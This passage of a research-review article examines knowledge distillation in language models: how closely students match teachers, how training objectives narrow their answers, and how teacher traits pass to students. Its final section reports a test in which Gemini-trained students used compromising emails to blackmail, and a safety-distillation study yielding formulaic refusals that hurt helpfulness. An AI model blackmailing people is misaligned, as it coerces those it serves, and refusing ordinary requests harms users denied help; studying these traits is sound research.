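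These 20 students were trained on the same teacher answers and started from the same initial weights. Cui and Pei say that they fixed every source of randomness except text sampling. If that included the order of the training examples, they repeated one calculation 20 times and produced what was in effect one model. The experiment shows that distillation is repeatable under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about two companies that start from different base models.

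In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the teacher's answers fixed and added random noise to DistilGPT2's weights before training. Even small changes could make the students less similar to the teacher and substantially increase the variation between students. The researchers also tracked one weight through training. With 1% to 5% noise, it at first changed much as it did in the unaltered model, but it settled at a different value. They conclude that the teacher's answers influence the student too weakly to cancel out differences in its starting weights.

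This explains an apparent contradiction in the paper, whose abstract says that ordinary distillation leaves "substantial inter-student variability". Students that learned from the same answers came out nearly the same if they had identical starting weights, but not if their starting weights differed. The second condition is closer to commercial practice, where base models differ by far more than 5% noise. Adding noise is an imperfect substitute for using another company's base model, because noise damages a trained model and some of the lost similarity may come from that damage.

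A further limitation is that Cui and Pei measure variation between language models by the variance of the students' similarity to the teacher, and never directly compare one student's answers with another's. Two students can be equally similar to the teacher and still differ from each other, just as two towns 50 kilometres from the capital can be next to each other or 100 kilometres apart. A large variance does show that the students differ, but a small variance shows that they are alike only if they are also very close to the teacher.

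By this measure, the regression theorem did not carry over to language models. The researchers trained ten students from the same initial weights. Raising the teacher's temperature made its answers more random, but the variance between students stayed about the same.

### Agreement between students as a goal

Cui and Pei consider variation between students a defect that should ideally vanish. This makes sense for a developer, who wants a second training run to produce the same product. But when many developers use the same teacher, that consistency would also make their products alike.

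The main proposed remedy is to collect several teacher answers to each question and average them. In linear regression, averaging k answers divides the variance between students by k, so four answers per question reduce it to a quarter. A refinement combines the teacher's estimate with the student's own and gives more weight to the less noisy one. Both methods made students more alike in linear regression and in small neural networks.

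The paper also says that language-model students become more consistent with one another, but its figures don't support this. With one teacher answer per question, the students' similarity to the reference answers averaged 0.319, with a variance between students of 0.015. With five answers and averaging, the students' answers improved, with similarity rising to 0.365, but the variance also rose, to 0.017.

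### How closely students follow their teachers

Researchers had doubts about fidelity well before the current models. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that students often struggle to imitate their teachers because of limits in the training process and the data, according to the summary by Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*.

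Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, studied distillation using 4,189 models trained on images, audio and text. In their main experiments, the student had the same architecture and initial weights as the teacher, so it could become an exact copy. They compared these students with two controls. The first started from the same weights but had no teacher and saw the training data in a different order. The second was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every possible answer the same probability. Any benefit that also appears with the fake teacher can't come from the real teacher's knowledge.

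The students learned partly from the true labels and partly from the teacher's probabilities, with the teacher's share of the training loss set at 10%, 50% or 90%. For each setting, the researchers trained ten students from each teacher and measured how often a student's top answer differed from the teacher's on test data. The table gives results for one teacher in each setting, with the teacher's share at 90%. The last column is twice the student's disagreement with the teacher, which is the most that two such students could disagree with each other.

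| Task and student | Independent model's disagreement with the teacher | Student's disagreement with the teacher | Limit for two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, same size as teacher | 4.5% | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| TinyImageNet photographs, same size | 15.3% | 15.1% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet with an augmented teacher, same size | 19.6% | 13.6% | 27.2% |
| Spoken commands, same size | 14.4% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
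| Shakespeare text, same size | 24.6% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Shakespeare text, smaller student | 25.2% | 21.4% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet photographs, smaller student | 26.4% | 23.5% | 47.0% |
| TinyImageNet photographs, smaller student | 49.8% | 49.7% | 99.4% |

The teacher reduced disagreement by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a third. The effect was tiny for the first TinyImageNet teacher, which had learned its training labels so well that its probabilities on the training images gave the student little extra information. The augmented teacher trained on randomly altered images and got only 84% of its training examples right, although it did better than the first teacher on new images. Its probabilities differed more from the labels, and its students followed it much more closely. Language models are probably more like this second teacher, because a sentence can usually continue in many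 reasonable ways and a good model spreads its probability among them.

In every row, the limit for two students is higher than the independent model's disagreement with the teacher. That disagreement is a fair baseline for models of the same size, because the teacher and the independent models all started from the same weights and differ only in the order of their training data. Two independent models should therefore disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with the teacher. So the students' fidelity is too low to guarantee that they are more alike than models without a shared teacher.

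The students may still be more alike than this limit suggests. On the Shakespeare text, two independent models that each depart from the teacher 24.6% of the time would disagree with each other at least 37% of the time if their departures were unrelated. They are expected to disagree only about 25% of the time, so they must often depart from the teacher on the same characters, probably because some characters are hard for any model to predict. The students' departures presumably overlap too, which would put their real disagreement well below the limit. Measuring it would require comparing the students' answers directly.

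Higher accuracy after distillation is poor evidence that the student has copied anything from its teacher, because a fake teacher can raise accuracy too. With the augmented TinyImageNet teacher, the best distilled students scored 64.4%, while the best models trained with the fake teacher scored 65.7%. The fake teacher helps by discouraging overconfident predictions, which helps a model on new data. On the Shakespeare text, the real teacher helped more, but only slightly (58.3% against 57.8%).

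### Students copy errors more than correct answers

In these experiments, agreement rose more where the teacher was wrong than where it was right. In the augmented TinyImageNet experiment, it rose by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong. Those images made up 36% of the test set, so shared errors account for more than 4 points of the roughly 6-point rise in overall agreement. On the Shakespeare text, agreement rose by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right.

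Part of this difference has a simple explanation. An independent model already agrees with the teacher on most questions that both answer correctly, so distillation has less room to raise agreement there. Mason-Williams and colleagues add an explanation from the training objective. If α is the teacher's share of the loss, training pulls the student's probability for a wrong answer towards

α × the teacher's probability for that answer

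Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer 60% probability and the right one 40%. At α = 0.9, the student's target is 54% for the wrong answer and 46% for the right one, so a student that matched it would repeat the mistake. At α = 0.5, the target is 30% for the wrong answer and 70% for the right one, so the student would choose the right answer. Sequence-level distillation from a commercial model usually has no separate label to correct the teacher's mistakes, which corresponds to α = 1.

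In one of their tests, students came to share a specific mistake. They trained a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then distilled it into students using the ordinary text. On the test prompts, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times, and independent models wrote it 106 times on average. At α = 0.9, ten students averaged 436, and the reported standard error implies that they typically differed from that average by only about 25. If these students otherwise resembled the ordinary Shakespeare students, their general predictions may still have differed from the teacher's nearly a fifth of the time, even though they wrote "tha" about equally often.

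### Same answers by different reasoning

Ramesh and colleagues studied larger language models. Their students, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their largest teacher had 14 billion. They tried three methods, including sequence-level distillation and a partly on-policy method, on 19 tasks in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and following instructions.

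Small Qwen students gave the same final answer as their 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% of problems in one set of arithmetic exercises and on 94.5% in another. Two students that each matched the teacher on 94.5% of problems could disagree with each other on at most 11%. But any two models that each solve 95% of the problems must agree on at least 90% of them, whoever taught them. High agreement on school arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of a teacher's influence unless it is corrected for accuracy.

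The paper also reports the rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) between agreement with the teacher and student performance. It was −0.63 on the second set of exercises and mostly weak elsewhere. Ramesh and colleagues infer that successful students often depart from their teachers. The −0.63 is hard to interpret, though, because "student performance" elsewhere in the paper means the improvement from distillation. If it means that here, a student that already solved nearly everything before distillation could agree closely with its teacher and still show almost no improvement.

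Their comparison of written reasoning is more informative, because two models can reach the same correct answer in different words. They scored how much the word sequences in each student's reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. Distillation increased this overlap more than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the correlation between overlap and performance was only 0.01 on two of the six mathematics tasks, and weakly negative on the other four. Evidently, a student can learn to get the right answer without learning to explain it the way its teacher does.

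The same researchers tested how much students depended on the teacher by adding random noise to its scores before distillation. Moderate noise lowered a student's results by a few points. Heavy noise reduced one Qwen student's mathematics result from 55.87% to 5.85%. These drops indicate that the students were learning from the teacher's scores, even though they reproduced its reasoning only loosely.

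### One teacher and several base models

The experiments so far mostly use students that began as the same model or as close relatives of their teacher. DeepSeek's distillations of R1 are a more realistic case, because they share a teacher but were built on different base models in the Qwen and Llama families. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared five of these students with one another and with their base models. Four of the five were built on Qwen models and one on a Llama model.

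The researchers give each model 250 short factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and record the 20 most likely next tokens, read from a layer near the end of the network. For each prompt, they score two models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number of different tokens across the two lists, then average the scores over all the prompts. Two lists with 10 tokens in common have 30 different tokens between them, so they score 0.33. Pairs of models with no documented relationship averaged 0.22, and pairs of a base model and a model fine-tuned from it averaged 0.39.

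For each of the five students, the researchers ranked 33 other models by this score.

| Student of R1 | Its base model | Score with its base | Closest other model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.26 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.27 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.31 | R1-Qwen-14B | 0.24 |
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.32 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.46 | R1-Qwen-32B | 0.47 |
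| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.57 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.58 |

Each student's base was one of its two closest models. The Llama student was closest to two Llama models that had not learned from R1, ahead of all four Qwen students that had. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored at most 0.24 with any other student of R1, barely above the average for unrelated models. In these rankings, a model's base generally mattered more than its teacher.

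R1-Qwen-14B is the exception, because it scored slightly higher with another student of R1 than with its own base. Their shared teacher could have made these two students more alike. But their bases came from the same developer and model generation, so they may have been just as similar before distillation.

Distillation did change these models considerably. The assistant that Alibaba made from Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 with that base, while the R1 student made from the same base scored 0.57. We can't tell from the rankings whether the student moved towards R1, because R1 was not among the 33 candidates. The prompts may also miss much of what the students had in common. DeepSeek used R1 to teach them reasoning, but Wu and colleagues looked only at the next token after an unfinished factual statement, without the formatting that marks a user's question to an assistant. Students could respond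 to a mathematics problem very similarly and still continue these statements as their bases would.

A direct test of homogenisation would compare the similarity of each pair of students with that of their base models. R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B score 0.47 with each other, so the test also needs the score between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. A base score well below 0.47 would mean that the students became more alike during distillation, and a score of 0.47 or more would mean that they did not, at least by this measure. Wu and colleagues left all six pairs of Qwen-based R1 students out of their averages for different kinds of relationship, because the models in each pair share a teacher but not a base.

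Even a clear increase would not by itself show that the teacher was the cause, since two models may grow more alike when they train on the same questions, whoever wrote the answers. The July 2026 experiment on self-identification included much of what is needed to separate the teacher's effect from that of the shared questions. It used several base models and both human and machine answers to the same questions, but it measured mainly what the models called themselves. Calculating the match probability for their other answers would show whether two different base models agree more after learning from the same teacher than after learning from different teachers.

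## How training objectives narrow a student's answers

When a student can't copy its teacher exactly, the training objective influences where the two differ. Some objectives push the student to spread its probability over all the teacher's answers, while others let it concentrate that probability on a few. The choice of objective affects how varied each student's answers are and can also affect how often two students of the same teacher give the same answer.

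### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Most distillation methods measure the mismatch between student and teacher with some form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If t_i is the teacher's probability for answer i and s_i is the student's, the two basic forms are

forward KL = Σ_i t_i log(t_i / s_i)

reverse KL = Σ_i s_i log(s_i / t_i)

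Forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is large when the student neglects an answer that the teacher often gives. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's own probability. It penalises the student for giving answers that are unlikely under the teacher, but an answer that the student never gives adds nothing to the total. If a teacher gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a student always gives the first, the forward KL is infinite because the student never gives the other two. The reverse KL is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69.

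Now suppose that a small student can't tell two prompts apart and has to answer both with the same probabilities. The teacher's probabilities are (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) for one prompt and (0.49, 0.01, 0.50) for the other. Forward KL is lowest when the student uses the average, (0.49, 0.255, 0.255). About a quarter of the time, this student gives an answer that the teacher would almost never give to that prompt. Reverse KL is lowest when the student multiplies the teacher's two probabilities for each answer, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). This student mostly gives the one answer that has a high teacher probability for both prompts.

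The teacher's entropy is 0.742 on each prompt. The forward-KL student's is 1.046 and the reverse-KL student's is 0.687, so one student is more varied than the teacher and the other is less varied. Zucchet and Linderman prove that the increase under forward KL is general. Once training has settled at an optimum, and averaged over the training data,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

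In the example, the remaining forward KL is 0.304, and 0.742 + 0.304 = 1.046. A student's answers become more varied as it matches its teacher less closely.

Reverse KL comes with no such guarantee. It usually lowers the student's entropy but can raise it when the student's task is too hard. For example, a teacher might give two possible answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on one prompt, and 0.01 and 0.99 on another. A student that couldn't tell the prompts apart would do best under either forward or reverse KL by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, which would make its answers far more varied than the teacher's. Zucchet and Linderman found such increases in entropy in a small simulated model but not, on average, in real language models.

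### The two divergences in language models

Training a student on text that its teacher wrote minimises the cross-entropy, which is the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so this amounts to minimising the forward KL. The theorem therefore predicts that the student will be somewhat more varied than its teacher, and that its entropy will equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two closely matched in the open OLMo 2 models after both pretraining and SFT.

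Even so, SFT left the OLMo models less varied than after pretraining. The theorem compares a student with the source of its training text, and fine-tuning text is much less varied than the web. A base model trained on a repetitive teacher's text can therefore lose most of its variety and still end up slightly more varied than that teacher.

On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, so either could explain why its students lose variety. To separate the two effects, Zucchet and Linderman distilled each of three Qwen3 teachers into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. They tested forward and reverse KL, each with training text written by the student and with text written by the teacher. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the text. Student-written text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence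 had two to three times as large an effect. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers. Reverse KL is therefore the main reason that on-policy distillation narrows a student's answers.

Forward KL also has risks when the student writes the text, because it can be very small even when training is going badly. It equals the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy, so it can be small when both are large. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes students for which this happened early in training. The teacher could barely predict the next token in their text, and its entropy approached that of a uniform choice among 163,000 tokens. The students still answered science and medical questions fairly well when sampled at temperatures up to 0.7, but their accuracy dropped sharply at a temperature of 1. High entropy can therefore mean that a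 student has become incoherent.

Developers can also choose a compromise such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the student and the teacher each are from the average of the two. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation methods, reverse KL gives the best performance and the least diversity, forward KL does the opposite, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence falls in between. The compromise is hard to tune, though. When Zucchet and Linderman moved from one divergence to the other in a simulation, entropy changed smoothly early in training but abruptly by the end.

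### Sharpened teachers and single answers

Even with forward KL, a student's answers will be narrow if the teacher's answers were narrow when the developer collected them. Sampling at temperature T raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. Hinton and colleagues used the same temperature for the teacher and the student during training. When a developer lowers only the teacher's temperature, the student learns to produce the sharpened probabilities at its own, unchanged temperature.

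Sampling at temperature 0.5 changes a teacher's answer probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). Two students that learn the new probabilities perfectly, when sampled at temperature 1, give the same answer 50% of the time, compared with 38% for two exact copies of the original teacher. If one of these students is then used as a teacher and also sampled at 0.5, the second generation of students has probabilities of about (0.87, 0.11, 0.02) and matches 76% of the time. A third generation would match 97% of the time. The two students in each generation have identical probabilities, so the whole increase comes from narrowing. The calculation is exact for one-token answers. In longer texts, the temperature sharpens the choice of each token, and the effect on whole answers is harder to predict.

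In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025), Cha and Cho tested the effect of a sharpened teacher in simulation and in language models. The simulation used data from eight separate Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. A student that could represent only one cluster spread across the middle of all eight, where there was hardly any data. Cha and Cho then trained a teacher with four clusters, sharpened it until it nearly always sampled from its heaviest one, and trained the same kind of student on those samples. This student settled on the region the teacher sampled most. They scored precision by how likely the student's samples were under the true distribution, and recall by how likely true samples were under the student's. Higher is better for both. Precision rose from −20.26 to −0.70, while recall fell from −2.64 to −42.45. Both students were trained with forward KL, so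 the narrowing came from the teacher's samples.

In the language-model test, Cha and Cho used the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 as the "true" distribution. They trained a smaller teacher on its text, then trained still smaller students on text the teacher generated at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 raised the students' precision from −4.52 to −0.79 and lowered their recall from −4.05 to −4.35. A model that kept repeating one very likely text would also score well on precision. The researchers tested only pretraining but expect the same trade-off in the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

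Keeping only one answer per prompt can also narrow a student, depending on how the developer picks the answer. Suppose a thousand differently worded prompts all ask for a favourite colour, and the teacher would say blue half the time. If the developer draws one answer at random for each prompt, about 500 will be blue and the rest will include other colours. A student that generalises across the wordings can learn the teacher's full range from these answers, although one that trains on them many times may memorise a single answer for each wording. If the developer keeps the teacher's most likely answer, which is the limit of lowering the temperature towards zero, all thousand answers will be blue. Two students that learned this perfectly would always give the same answer.

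### Narrow students that never match

Narrowing doesn't always make students more alike. Suppose a teacher gives two answers equally often, and one student always gives the first while another always gives the second. Each student is narrower than the teacher, but the two never agree, whereas two exact copies of the teacher would agree half the time. Both students have a reverse KL of 0.69, so switching to the other's answer would not improve either one's score on the objective.

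More generally, suppose each student settles on a single answer, and the chance that it settles on a given answer equals the teacher's probability for that answer. If the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two students settle on the same answer 38% of the time, which is as often as two copies of the teacher would match. Any given pair of students now matches either always or never, but the average match rate across pairs hasn't changed. It increases only if students tend to settle on the same answers.

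Sampling a shared teacher at low temperature makes its students more alike, because they all learn to favour the answers that the teacher already favoured. It may also make students of different teachers less alike. Suppose a second teacher has probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Perfect students of the two teachers will match 29% of the time, compared with 38% for two perfect students of the first teacher. If both developers sample at temperature 0.5, these rates become 19% and 50%, so sharpening increases the effect of sharing a teacher from 9 percentage points to about 31.

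With reverse KL, the direction of narrowing is less predictable. In a small simulation for *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), Jin, Min and colleagues had a student choose among 80 options, five of which the teacher favoured. The student's top choice changed about 7 times during training when the teacher's preferences were strong and about 84 times when they were weak. Two students of a teacher with weak preferences could therefore finish training with different top choices, but the simulation did not compare final choices across runs.

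### Success over many attempts

Researchers can measure variety on problems with right answers by letting a model try each problem several times. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 50% with either one attempt or sixteen. If another model has a 50% chance on every problem, it also scores 50% with one attempt, but almost 100% with sixteen. A model that gains little from extra attempts is mostly solving the same problems each time and failing the same ones.

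*Influence-Directed Distillation* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) used this measure for on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Each student was an ordinary Qwen3 model, and its teacher was the same model after extra training in mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on four mathematics contests, first for one attempt and then for sixteen.

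| Contest | Student before distillation | Student after distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7% / 56.7% | 54.6% / 78.7% | 53.3% / 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.5% / 56.7% | 51.8% / 65.7% | 53.5% / 73.3% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 23.1% / 39.0% | 26.5% / 51.7% | 26.7% / 53.5% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 11.2% / 36.7% | 31.2% / 58.3% | 35.4% / 63.3% |

On average, the distilled student was 1.2 percentage points behind its teacher with one attempt and 3.9 points behind with sixteen. With sixteen attempts, the larger student, which has 8 billion parameters, also trailed its teacher on all four contests. Some of the gaps are small, and each problem in a 30-problem AIME contest is worth 3.3 points. Distillation greatly improved the student's own sixteen-attempt score, but the student did not gain the full range of its teacher's successes.

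Jin and colleagues found a larger loss when they examined individual tokens. They counted the tokens where a model's prediction was very uncertain, which are often points where a solution could go several ways. These made up 18.5% of tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, but only 6.8% for its 1.7-billion-parameter student.

Yang and colleagues traced most of the lost entropy to tokens on which student and teacher already nearly agreed. The correction at each of these tokens is tiny and teaches the student little, but the many corrections add up, steadily shifting the student's probability toward the tokens it already rated most likely.

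### When a model is its own teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, one model serves as both student and teacher. The student attempts a question several times, and the teacher, which can see one of the correct attempts, scores the others token by token. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared this method with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice science questions. With one attempt, a self-distilled Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 72.7%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 71.9%. With sixteen attempts, the self-distilled model scored 78.7% and the other model scored 83.6%. For an OLMo model, self-distillation led by 7.1 points with one attempt and trailed by 8.5 with sixteen.

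The sixteen-attempt scores are better evidence of variety than of ability. A model guessing at random on four-option questions would be right at least once in sixteen attempts about 99% of the time. A low score therefore shows that a model keeps choosing the same wrong option.

The cause lies partly in the objective itself. Reinforcement learning gives every correct answer the same reward, so in theory it leaves the relative odds of two correct answers unchanged. In self-distillation, the teacher gives higher scores to attempts that resemble the correct answer it has seen, and that answer is more likely to be a common one. For two correct answers, the ideal result of training is

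new odds = old odds × (b₁ / b₂)^(1/(1+β))

where b₁ and b₂ are the average factors by which seeing a correct example raises the model's probability for each answer, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a common method is three times as likely as a rare one, and correct examples boost it twice as much. With no penalty, the odds go from 3:1 to 6:1, even though both methods are correct.

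In a simulation, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave a model 100 possible actions, with equal rewards in two separate regions. The self-distilled model collapsed onto the region it had slightly favoured at the start, and no penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this. Two models with the same starting preferences would therefore narrow in the same direction, while models with different preferences could become less alike. This is consistent with the finding that R1's students mostly remained closest to their base models or near relatives of them.

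Reverse KL makes the problem worse because the teacher is derived from the student. When the student loses variety, the next version of the teacher loses it too. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments, entropy collapsed when they used self-distillation with reverse KL, and also when they used the current student as the teacher. A teacher that changed more slowly prevented the collapse.

However, token entropy can be a misleading measure of how varied a model's answers are. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than those trained by reinforcement learning, but they gained less from extra attempts. A model can vary its wording while always following the same approach, so Zucchet and Linderman's results are stronger evidence of a change in token choices than of a change in the content of the answers.

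Self-distillation can also narrow a model when the teacher isn't shown an answer. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues gave the teacher written safety principles. Its responses became shorter, more cautious and less varied, and reverse KL made the student even narrower. On one benchmark, the student's answers beat the original model's 64.5% of the time for safety but only 25% of the time for helpfulness. Many of the student's answers were formulaic refusals. If several developers used similar principles in this way, their models might learn similar refusals and so become more alike, even without a shared teacher.

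### Image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by removing random noise in many small steps, and distillation trains a student to do the same in a few. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. Every student scored higher than its teacher when each model produced one image per prompt, but in 16 of the 20 comparisons the teacher overtook the student as the number of images rose towards 256. Objectives that match the teacher's overall distribution of images, often by a form of reverse KL, narrowed the students' output more than objectives that teach a shortcut along the teacher's path from noise to image. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the loss of diversity occurred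 in the student's first step. Adding a few trainable parameters active only in that step raised one student's diversity score from 0.214 to 0.294, above its teacher's 0.269, while two measures of image quality fell by 0.7% and 1.5%.

### What the remedies restore

For language models, Jin and colleagues kept reverse KL but added forward KL at tokens where the teacher was uncertain. This restored much of the student's uncertainty at those tokens. With eight attempts per problem, the average success rate over six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, and the largest student gained the most. They also tried rewarding the student for high entropy, which produced about as much entropy but left the student's probabilities further from the teacher's where the teacher was uncertain. The results were generally slightly worse.

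In Wen and colleagues' safety experiment, the same remedy restored most of the lost helpfulness but removed nearly all the improvement in safety, because the student again gave some probability to answers that the principles were meant to exclude. They instead fine-tuned the teacher first on a mixture of cautious and fuller answers, which they report improved both safety and helpfulness.

Yang and colleagues' remedy reduces the updates that would lower the student's entropy, especially where student and teacher already agree. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, it raised sixteen-attempt success by 1.8 to 8.3 points and hardly changed single-attempt success. They also tested Jin and colleagues' method, which gained 0.9 to 5.6 points. The comparison may not be exact. On the AIME contests, all the new method's sixteen-attempt scores are multiples of one-thirtieth, but almost none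 of the competing methods' scores are, which suggests that the researchers estimated the two sets differently.

More varied examples did not help self-distillation. Nicolicioiu and colleagues averaged the feedback from three copies of the teacher, each of which saw a different correct answer, and success over sixteen attempts stayed about the same. In a separate task, finding paths through a graph, they supplied increasingly varied correct examples from other models, but the students still used few different routes. Explicitly rewarding different routes did increase variety in models trained by reinforcement learning.

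A customer who receives only text can't use Jin's or Yang's method, but can collect several answers per prompt and, if the provider allows it, sample them at a temperature of 1. In Cha and Cho's experiment, students trained on text sampled at that temperature had the highest recall of any distilled students, but also the lowest precision.

In all these experiments, researchers scored each student's variety separately, so the results don't show whether the remedies make students more or less alike. Either is possible. Suppose a remedy makes two students exactly reproduce a teacher that gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The students would then match 38% of the time, which is less often than before if they had both settled on the first answer and always matched, but more often if they had settled on different answers and never matched. To find out which case is more common,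 researchers would have to train several students from different base models, with and without the remedy, and compare the students' answers to the same prompts.

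## How a teacher's traits reach its students

Developers distil a model to pass on skills, such as writing code or following instructions. The student may also pick up inherited traits, which are behaviours of the teacher that nobody meant to transfer. Identity leakage is one example, and a tendency to deny well-documented facts is a more harmful one. Experiments in 2026 found that deleting the teacher's answers that show an unwanted trait before training often fails to keep the student from inheriting it, and that having a different model answer the same prompts works better.

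### One base model and four sets of answers

In June 2026, the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for the source of three behaviours in the company's own Gemini models:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The team used 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, and counted the responses that expressed such doubt.
- Blackmail occurs in a contrived test in which a model working as an office assistant comes across compromising emails. The score is the share of runs in which the model uses them as a threat.
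- Negative emotion is the distress a model expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Another model rates its intensity from 0 to 10.

Gemini 3 Flash showed all three behaviours after SFT on Google's data, while OLMo 3 showed none of them after SFT on its own data. The two models differ in pretraining, fine-tuning prompts and the answers to those prompts, and any of these could be the cause. To separate them, the team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, sampled at random from OLMo's fine-tuning data. One set was the original answers from OLMo's data, written by DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

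Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on OLMo's data. Results with answers from Kimi and GLM confirmed that the choice of teacher made the difference. The base model and the prompts were the same each time, so the cause must lie in the answers. The Gemini student trained on OLMo's data noticed that the emails could be used as a threat only slightly less often than the other students, and it was the least likely to use them that way when it did notice. Its result therefore isn't explained by a failure to notice the opportunity, though weak students sometimes pass the blackmail test only for that reason, and OLMo itself almost never noticed.

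The students' scores rose and fell with their teachers' scores but did not match them. Students expressed less confusion about the date than their teachers did, and they blackmailed more often. The team describes the process as messier than direct copying, which would have produced matching rates.

The teacher accounted for most of two of the three traits but little of the third, negative emotion. Negative emotion fell when the team replaced Google's prompts with OLMo's, and then stayed about the same whichever model had written the answers. The OLMo base model also scored much lower on it than the Gemini base model after training on the same data, so part of this trait seems to come from pretraining.

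These students had only SFT, whereas commercial models are trained further. Google DeepMind's earlier *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that SFT-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. For Gemini at least, traits acquired during SFT are therefore likely to reach users, though the DeepMind team warns against assuming the same of other companies' models.

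### Deleting answers and replacing them

The team also used this experiment to test filtering. They mixed answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with OLMo's original answers to the same 10,000 prompts. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's answers, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share. A smaller share was enough to increase blackmail.

They then chose the prompts deliberately. For 734 prompts, one or both answers mentioned a date, and for 540, one or both involved role-play. Gemini's answers to the date prompts were enough to produce date confusion, and its answers to the role-play prompts were enough to produce blackmail, even when all the other answers came from OLMo's data. Each trait disappeared when OLMo's data supplied the answers to that small group of prompts and Gemini supplied the rest.

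Deleting the 5% to 7% of examples most closely connected with the trait had almost no effect, and a student trained on Gemini's remaining answers still had it. This is probably because deletion removes evidence without adding anything to contradict it. When a student that was trained on no answers about dates is given a document dated 2026, it generalises from thousands of other Gemini answers, all consistent with Gemini's way of responding. Replacing an answer, unlike deleting it, gives the student an example of a different response to learn from.

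This explanation fits date confusion better than blackmail, which seems to have many causes. Almost every group of Gemini answers that the team added to OLMo's data raised the blackmail rate. One such group covered 89 prompts, under 1% of the total. These came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the two sources had refused to answer each of them. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini generally tends to role-play, and that students learning this tendency treat the blackmail test as a story in which to play a part.

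Deleting training examples also failed in a companion study, Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Removing the bold markers from every example also left bold text as common as before.

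The ranking methods do not explain why filtering clearly reduced only one of the seven habits, refusals of harmful requests. In a separate test, training on 12,000 examples, half of which contained risky financial advice, made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. A language model acting as judge picked out 97% of the bad examples, and removing the ones it chose cut the rate to zero. Removing the same number at random left the rate at 13.9%. Filtering can therefore work when a trait comes from one identifiable batch of data.

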